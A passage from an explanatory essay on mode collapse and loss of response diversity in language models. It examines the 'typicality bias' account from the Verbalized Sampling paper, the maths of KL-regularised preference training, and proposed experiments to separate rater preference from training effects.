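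Both positions require somebody to decide how varied the responses should be. An objective that includes diversity cannot simply add a fixed score for each response, for the reasons given earlier, so the reward has to depend on the model's other responses or on how often it gives each one. Staying close to the reference model does not settle how much variety is right either, because if web text or earlier training made one joke too common, the KL penalty helps keep it common.

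### Too much variety, and variety that a model cannot use

If there is a target for how varied responses should be, a model's responses can be too varied or too similar. Skobelev and colleagues call a model over-dispersed when its responses match or resemble one another less often than those of the people it is meant to imitate. On their programming problems, the typical similarity between a model's programs before fine-tuning ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human figure. Both Qwen models were below 1 and both Gemma models were above it. Fine-tuning on human solutions made the Qwen models' programs more alike, which was an improvement because they had been more varied than the human ones.

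Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python code.

On survey questions, the smaller Qwen model started closest to human diversity, but a little fine-tuning made its answers less diverse. On the General Social Survey, an American survey, the typical chance that two of its answers matched rose to 2.22 times the human figure before coming back down. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the typical chance of a match stayed within 10% of the human figure for all four models.

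A model can also lack variety because it cannot produce more good responses without also producing more bad ones. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) define validity as the total probability that a model gives to valid responses, and diversity as

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

where $H$ is the entropy in nats among the valid responses and $|V|$ is the number of possible valid responses. If the ten coffee jokes are the only valid ones, Model B scores 1 and Model A scores 0.1. The researchers attribute the low diversity of current models to two faults in how they assign probabilities to the next token.

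One fault is that a few valid tokens take most of the probability, while many others share a long tail with invalid ones. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 90%, ten other valid tokens have 0.5% each, and a thousand invalid tokens have 0.005% each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the total for the ten less common valid tokens from 5% to 11%, but it also increases the total for the invalid tokens from 5% to 53%.

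The other fault is that the model ranks some invalid tokens as more likely than some valid ones. A program that discards every token below a certain rank must then exclude some valid tokens or admit some invalid ones. The losses compound as the text gets longer. If a cut-off keeps 90% of the valid tokens at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the valid responses remain possible.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found these problems across 14 models. To test how the models ordered tokens, they forced a model to continue with various tokens, let it finish the text, and had another language model judge whether the result was valid. Larger models ranked valid tokens slightly better, but with a cut-off where 80% of the remaining tokens were valid, models of every size still excluded most of the valid tokens. A low temperature may therefore be the best setting available for a particular model, but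 users still miss good responses that a better calibrated model would give them.

### Three prompts with different right answers

The right response distribution depends on the prompt and on what people will use the responses for. The table gives three examples, counting different wordings of the same answer as one. It assumes that 500 names would suit the parent and that 60% of the people who fit the survey description agree with the statement.

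| Prompt | Right response distribution | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra every time | 1 |
| Suggest a name for my baby | Each suitable name about 0.2% of the time | 0.002 |
| Answer this survey question as a person with these characteristics | 60% "agree", 40% "disagree" | 0.52 |

When the question is what the capital of Australia is, any variety in content is an error. A model that is only 70% sure of Canberra should still name it every time and say that it is unsure. Naming Sydney in 30% of responses would mislead some users without telling anyone that the model is unsure. Lake and colleagues make the same exception for mathematics, where the ideal model gives the one correct answer. Per-response ratings work well here because a rater who knows the answer can recognise every mistake without seeing another response.

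No name is correct for the baby, and each of the 500 might please the parent equally. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable target, although the request doesn't require exact equality. Using the proportions in a birth register would favour names that parents already hear often. A list of 20 names would help each parent choose, but if every parent got the same list and they chose evenly from it, each name would go to 5% of the babies, about seven times the share of Jacob, the most popular name in the 2008 United States register. As with the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, each person could be pleased with the help while the results became more alike, and ratings of single suggestions would not reveal the loss of variety.

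The simulated survey has to match the real share of each answer, so more variety can be as wrong as less. An even split between "agree" and "disagree" has higher entropy than the real answers but understates how many people agree. Matching the human level of diversity is not enough either. A model that answers "agree" 40% of the time has the same entropy as the population, and the same chance that two answers match, but it gets the majority wrong. The researcher therefore has to compare the shares themselves. An answer that presents both sides, like Llama 2 Chat's, would be unusable because each simulated person has to choose an option.

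At temperature 0, a model answers a given prompt the same way every time, which is right only for the prompt about the capital. At temperature 1, it gets all three prompts right only if its probabilities already match the distributions in the table.

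## Is a rater who prefers the typical answer biased?

Two coffee jokes can be equally good even when one sounds much more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to choose the familiar one, and that training turns this tendency into mode collapse. They call the tendency typicality bias and support it with findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect). They also tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and to accept information less critically when it fits what they already know. A rater could therefore favour typical text without meaning to.

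### The evidence from ratings

Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training on instructions or preferences. They write a rater's score for a response as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's true usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under the base model, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. If the weight $\alpha$ is zero, typicality does not affect the score. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher score.

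They estimated $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a public data set in which people rated responses separately for correctness, overall helpfulness and other qualities. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for the difference in correctness.

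| Base model | Pairs | Estimate of $\alpha$ | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 | 1.83 |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation. An odds ratio of 1.42 means that a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival gets the higher rating 59% of the time, rather than 50%. (The odds ratios are larger in the full set because its pairs differ more in typicality.) The Decoder greatly overstated this preference in *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, which reported that raters "almost always" picked the most likely answer.

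Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference data sets and counted how often five smaller base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response than to the other one. An anonymous version of *Verbalized Sampling*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, gives the percentages.

| Data set | Source of the judgements | Preferred response was likelier |
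|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

The text of both versions gives these rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest is only 1.6 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so that rate is consistent with no preference. The counts are also not adjusted for correctness, because most of these data sets have no separate ratings for it. The pattern is at least as strong in GPT-4's judgements as in people's judgements of summaries, so it is not evidence of a specifically human habit, although GPT-4 may have learned it from people.

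The paper's preprint presents the numbers as raters' preference for text to which base models assign high probability, while its conference submission presents the same numbers as base models' agreement with human preferences. A count of agreements fits both descriptions. People may like a response because it is typical, or a base model may give good responses higher probabilities because it has learned from a lot of competent writing.

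### From a slight preference to a sharper distribution

The formula for the best response distribution under a KL penalty multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With the typicality term included in the score, and the prompt left out of the notation, this gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

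The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The noise term has disappeared because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The second step holds because $\exp\big((\alpha/\beta) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$.

For equally useful responses, the last factor is also the same, so training raises the ratio between their probabilities to the power $\gamma$. Suppose the reference model tells joke $a$ twice as often as the equally good joke $b$. If $\gamma = 3$, the ratio becomes

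$$\left(\frac{2}{1}\right)^3 = \frac{8}{1}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 are enough to raise joke $a$'s share from 67% to 89% and the chance that two draws match from 0.56 to 0.80. With that $\alpha$, raters would choose $a$ over $b$ only 53% of the time.

If the reference model produces ten equally good jokes equally often, they remain equally common for every value of $\gamma$. A preference for typical responses enlarges differences in frequency already present in the reference model.

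### Why 0.57 does not fit into the formula

With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ would be 6.7, and a ratio of 2:1 would become about 104:1. But the estimate and the formula use different units. The formula needs the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens, while the regression used the average per token. For a response of $T$ tokens, the sum is $T$ times the average, so the exponent that corresponds to the estimate $\hat\alpha$ is

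$$\gamma_T = 1 + \frac{\hat\alpha}{\beta T}$$

| Length of response | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 58 | 571 |
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.85 | 29.5 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.29 | 3.85 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a 2:1 ratio between two responses of 200 tokens becomes only 2.04:1. Applying the weight of 0.57 to whole responses would also be inconsistent with the ratings used to estimate it. The odds ratio implies that a standard deviation among the matched pairs was about 0.62 per token, or 123 over 200 tokens. With a weight of 0.57, the two scores would therefore differ by 70 points, and raters would almost never choose the less typical response. They choose it 41% of the time.

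Typicality can still have a large effect on long responses. Suppose the reference model writes conventional stories half of the time and unusual ones half of the time, and the conventional stories are one standard deviation more typical per token. Each unusual story is then far less likely than each conventional one, but there are far more of them. The typicality term adds 0.35 to the score of every conventional story. At $\beta = 0.1$, this changes the odds of a conventional story over an unusual one from even to about 33:1, although the exponent for two individual stories is close to 1. The formula with a single $\gamma$ therefore illustrates well how typicality can reduce diversity, but the HelpSteer estimate does not give the value of $\gamma$.

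The derivation also assumes that raters find text more typical the more probable it is under the reference model used in training. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ with base models, but developers usually start preference training from a fine-tuned model. If the two models differ in which answers are most probable, the typicality term shifts training towards the base model's most probable answers, which may counteract some of the narrowing from fine-tuning.

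### What makes a preference a bias?

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it differs from the true value on average. A rater who is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, with no pattern, makes errors but isn't biased. Calling a rater's preference a bias therefore requires a true value to compare the ratings with, and evidence that they miss it in a consistent direction.

Sometimes it is clear what people are supposed to judge. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026), participants checked records for mistakes, and some records were unusual but valid. Flagging one of these counted as a bias, because the participant had treated an unusual record as a wrong one. The researchers set in advance how often careful people might do this, and tested whether participants exceeded that rate.

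*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models that judge responses. It changes a feature that should not matter for the task, keeps the quality of the response the same, and counts any resulting change in preference as bias. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), by contrast, a model has a "choice bias" if it gives the same answer in at least 20 of 30 samples when many answers would be valid. A model can be biased by that definition even if no rater ever made a mistake.

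The target in Zhang and colleagues' equation is $r_{\text{true}}$, with correctness as its proxy, but a useful answer needs more than correctness. Suppose a student asks how photosynthesis works and gets two correct explanations, one in the usual order with the usual terms and one built around an unusual comparison. The usual explanation may well be easier to follow. If the target is the best single answer for this student, a rater who prefers it is right.

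Matching on correctness cannot rule this out. Suppose raters care about correctness and clarity but give no weight to typicality. If each point of clarity adds $\kappa$ to the score, and responses are on average $\delta$ points clearer for each unit of typicality, a regression that leaves clarity out gives approximately

$$\hat\alpha \approx \alpha + \kappa\delta$$

With $\alpha = 0$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\delta = 0.57$, the estimate would be about 0.57, even though no rater favours typical text for its own sake. HelpSteer also has ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the regressions don't adjust for them.

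Length could also contribute. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that people chose slightly longer responses on average in the data it analyses. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, point out that when a model reads a text without the prompt, the first few tokens are the hardest to predict, so short texts look unusual when predictability is averaged over tokens. Including the prompt first reduces this problem, but later tokens may still be easier to predict because more text precedes them. If so, a preference for longer answers would look partly like a preference for typical ones.

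A developer may instead want a good distribution of responses. A rater's choice between two jokes is not an estimate of how often a model should tell each one, so it cannot be a biased estimate of that, just as a thermometer reading is not a biased estimate of humidity.

A loss of diversity therefore doesn't prove that raters are biased. The 55% vote that became a 98% share could have come from people who judged both jokes accurately. High ratings don't prove that raters are unbiased either, because raters who overvalue familiar phrases will give high ratings to a model that has learned to use them.

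### Four explanations for the same ratings

A preference for typical text could be a mistake. Ease of reading can make a weak argument seem sound, and a rater who realised that this had led to a high score might want to change it. *Verbalized Sampling* still calls typicality bias a "fundamental, pervasive data-level driver" of mode collapse in its ICML 2026 abstract. The HelpSteer estimates are substantial and similar across the two base models.

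Model judges provide some further support. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that these judges favour responses from related models, partly because such responses are more predictable to them. A response's likelihood still predicted the judges' votes after adjustment for quality, style and length. But the paper leaves open whether likelihood causes the preference, and the judges were not people. For human raters, the HelpSteer regressions show a preference that correctness doesn't explain, but they don't show that this preference is a mistake.

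The success of Zhang and colleagues' remedy does not settle the matter either. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks a model for several responses together with their probabilities. The conference submission gives these average diversity scores, in percent:

| Task | One response per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
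| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement (nearly nine tenths for jokes) came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the method performed about as well as asking for many answers, or slightly worse. These results show that a model can still produce varied answers after training, but they do little to show whether a preference for typical text caused the collapse.

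Raters may also prefer typical text because it is better. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, especially for clarity, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. Revised text isn't necessarily more typical, but raters who guessed that a model was involved mentioned the text's limited range of words and sentence lengths.

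Nik Khah and Bahreini found it hard to separate predictability from quality when they tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in how predictable they were. Asking Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for improbable stories did not make the stories less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 did, but one of the four resulting stories they read closely included a description of a river on a map and then a question about why the river was missing from the map. They also selected the less predictable stories from ordinary samples, and two of the four they read had similar breaks in logic.

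They read eight pairs of stories in total, without knowing how either story was made, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. A rater who chose the more predictable story in such pairs would often be choosing the one that made sense.

The sample is tiny, the two researchers were the only raters, and they chose four of the pairs for their unusually large differences. One of the less predictable stories also got 4.5 and was the better of its pair. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) finds that the link between a response's probability and its correctness depends on the task, the model and the sampling method. More probable answers were often more likely to be correct across different questions, but probability was a poor guide to correctness among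 responses to the same prompt, which are what a rater compares. Typicality can therefore be associated with quality in some kinds of text without being a reliable sign of it.

Another explanation is that training causes the loss of diversity. Even if raters judged every pair correctly, the training objective could turn small differences in reward into near-identical responses. The loss often begins earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues attribute models' failure to choose evenly between options to instruction tuning. On prompts that asked for an even choice, more than 94% of calls gave the same option, and on some prompts the gap between log-probabilities exceeded 14. Turning a 2:1 ratio into a gap of that size would take a $\gamma$ of about 20.

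Nik Khah and Bahreini give another reason to doubt that a preference for typical text has to be involved. They tested successive versions of Zephyr and OLMo-2 as writers and as judges. After DPO, Zephyr's stories were 24% less surprising per token to another model than the base model's stories, and OLMo-2's were 7% less surprising. But when they asked the trained versions which of two stories was better, the estimated preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point. The data were compatible with growth of up to about 5 points in the pairs that differed most. The models are small, the experiment used only ten story prompts, and Zephyr's preference data came from GPT-4. A model's answer to "which is better?" may also differ from the preferences that DPO built into its writing.

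The training objective cannot account for the whole effect in the formula, though. The exponent contains $\alpha$ as well as $\beta$, and when $\alpha$ is zero, a low $\beta$ leaves equally good jokes in their original proportions. Training needs some difference in reward to amplify. Accidental differences would favour the common joke on some prompts and the rare one on others, while a preference for typical text would consistently favour the common joke. A low $\beta$ and a preference for typical text can therefore be parts of the same cause.

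Finally, the problem may lie in the question. If a developer asks which joke is better, the rater's answer cannot convey a wish for variety, so on this view it would be unfair to call the rater biased for failing to protect it. This explains why ratings do not reveal a loss of diversity, but not why common jokes become more common, since raters who were indifferent to typicality could answer the same question without causing that shift.

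Changing the wording can also create new problems, at least with model judges. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "more creative", one fine-tuned version of Zephyr preferred a story with its words shuffled at random to the original 87% of the time. When asked which was "better", it chose the original 88% of the time. Whoever writes the question has to specify what kind of variety is worth having, and that a response must still be good.

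### Tests that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would be to add coherence, complexity, verbosity and length to the HelpSteer regression and see how much of the 0.57 remains. If the estimate fell close to zero, typicality was mostly a proxy for those qualities. If it hardly changed, anyone who believes that typical text is better would have to name some other quality that explains the ratings. Nobody appears to have published this analysis.

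If adjusting for coherence lowers the estimate of bias, the adjustment may have removed part of a real bias, because a rater who likes familiar text may also rate it as more coherent. For explanations, researchers could avoid this problem by testing how well readers understood each response instead of asking for their impressions. If readers learned equally well from two explanations but raters still preferred the typical one, the preference would look much more like an error.

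*JudgmentBench* (2026) suggests another design. In most of its original pairs, the better response was also longer. The researchers reversed which response was longer, had people judge pairs again, and calculated how much of the preference had followed length. A researcher could reverse typicality in the same way, by rewriting the typical response in unusual language and the unusual one in typical language. If the originally typical response won a smaller share of the votes after the rewriting, half of that drop would count as the effect of typicality. The average of its shares before and after, minus 50%, would count as the effect of everything else about the response.

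If its share fell from 59% to 45%, typicality would account for 7 points and the rest of the response for 2. If it stayed at 59%, typicality would account for nothing. But *JudgmentBench* warns that its method does not separate a bias towards length from real quality, since longer responses may contain more useful analysis. Similarly, rewriting a response in familiar language could make it clearer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare models, notes that it is similarly hard to separate the influence of style from what users really want.

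Researchers could avoid that difficulty by changing how familiar a text is to the rater, because the text itself would stay the same. Some raters could read an unusual explanation several times over a week, mixed in with other material, before comparing it with a typical one. Others would compare the two without having seen either before. If the first group chose the unusual explanation more often, familiarity alone would have raised its rating. The psychologist Robert Zajonc varied exposure this way in 1968 with material such as nonsense words, but nobody seems to have done it with responses rated for training a language model. Repeated reading may also improve raters' understanding of the explanation, so the researchers would need to check comprehension.

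Showing raters the typical answer repeatedly would test a different question, whether they come to want variety. A rater might prefer the usual coffee joke on Monday and want a different one by Friday. The first rating would then be accurate for someone new to the joke but wrong for a regular user. If raters still preferred the usual joke after hearing it many times, that would count against the idea that they would want variety if asked. People get bored of repeated jokes, which makes jokes a good choice for this test but a poor one for studying whether familiarity raises ratings.

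Researchers could test whether the question is responsible by asking the same people to judge both single responses and sets. For example, a rater who prefers joke $a$ to jokes $b$ and $c$ would also choose between giving $a$ to three users and giving each user a different joke. If the rater chose the mixed set, that would show that the usual question had missed a preference for variety. Choosing $a$ for everyone would suggest that the rater considers it the best answer each time. Chang and colleagues' hiring experiments compared single choices with whole sets, but used different participants for each, and no one appears to have run this test with typical and unusual responses from a language model. The order of the questions would matter, since someone who has just judged a set may have variety in mind when judging the next pair.

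Separating the effect of the ratings from that of the training objective would require training several models. A developer could estimate how much typicality adds to each reward, subtract it, and train one model on the adjusted rewards and another on the original ones, using the same starting model and the same $\beta$. If only the model trained on the original rewards collapsed, the preference for typical text would have caused much of the loss of diversity. If both collapsed, the remaining differences in reward or the training objective would be enough to cause the collapse. Repeating the comparison at several values of $\beta$ would show how far the two causes depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues tested a change to the prompt instead, and the conference version of *Verbalized Sampling* leaves reducing the bias in reward models to future work.

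The adjustment might also remove some real quality from the rewards, if typical responses are clearer. Ratings of the two models' responses could not show whether this had happened, because raters who overvalue familiar text would score the adjusted model lower even if its responses were just as good.
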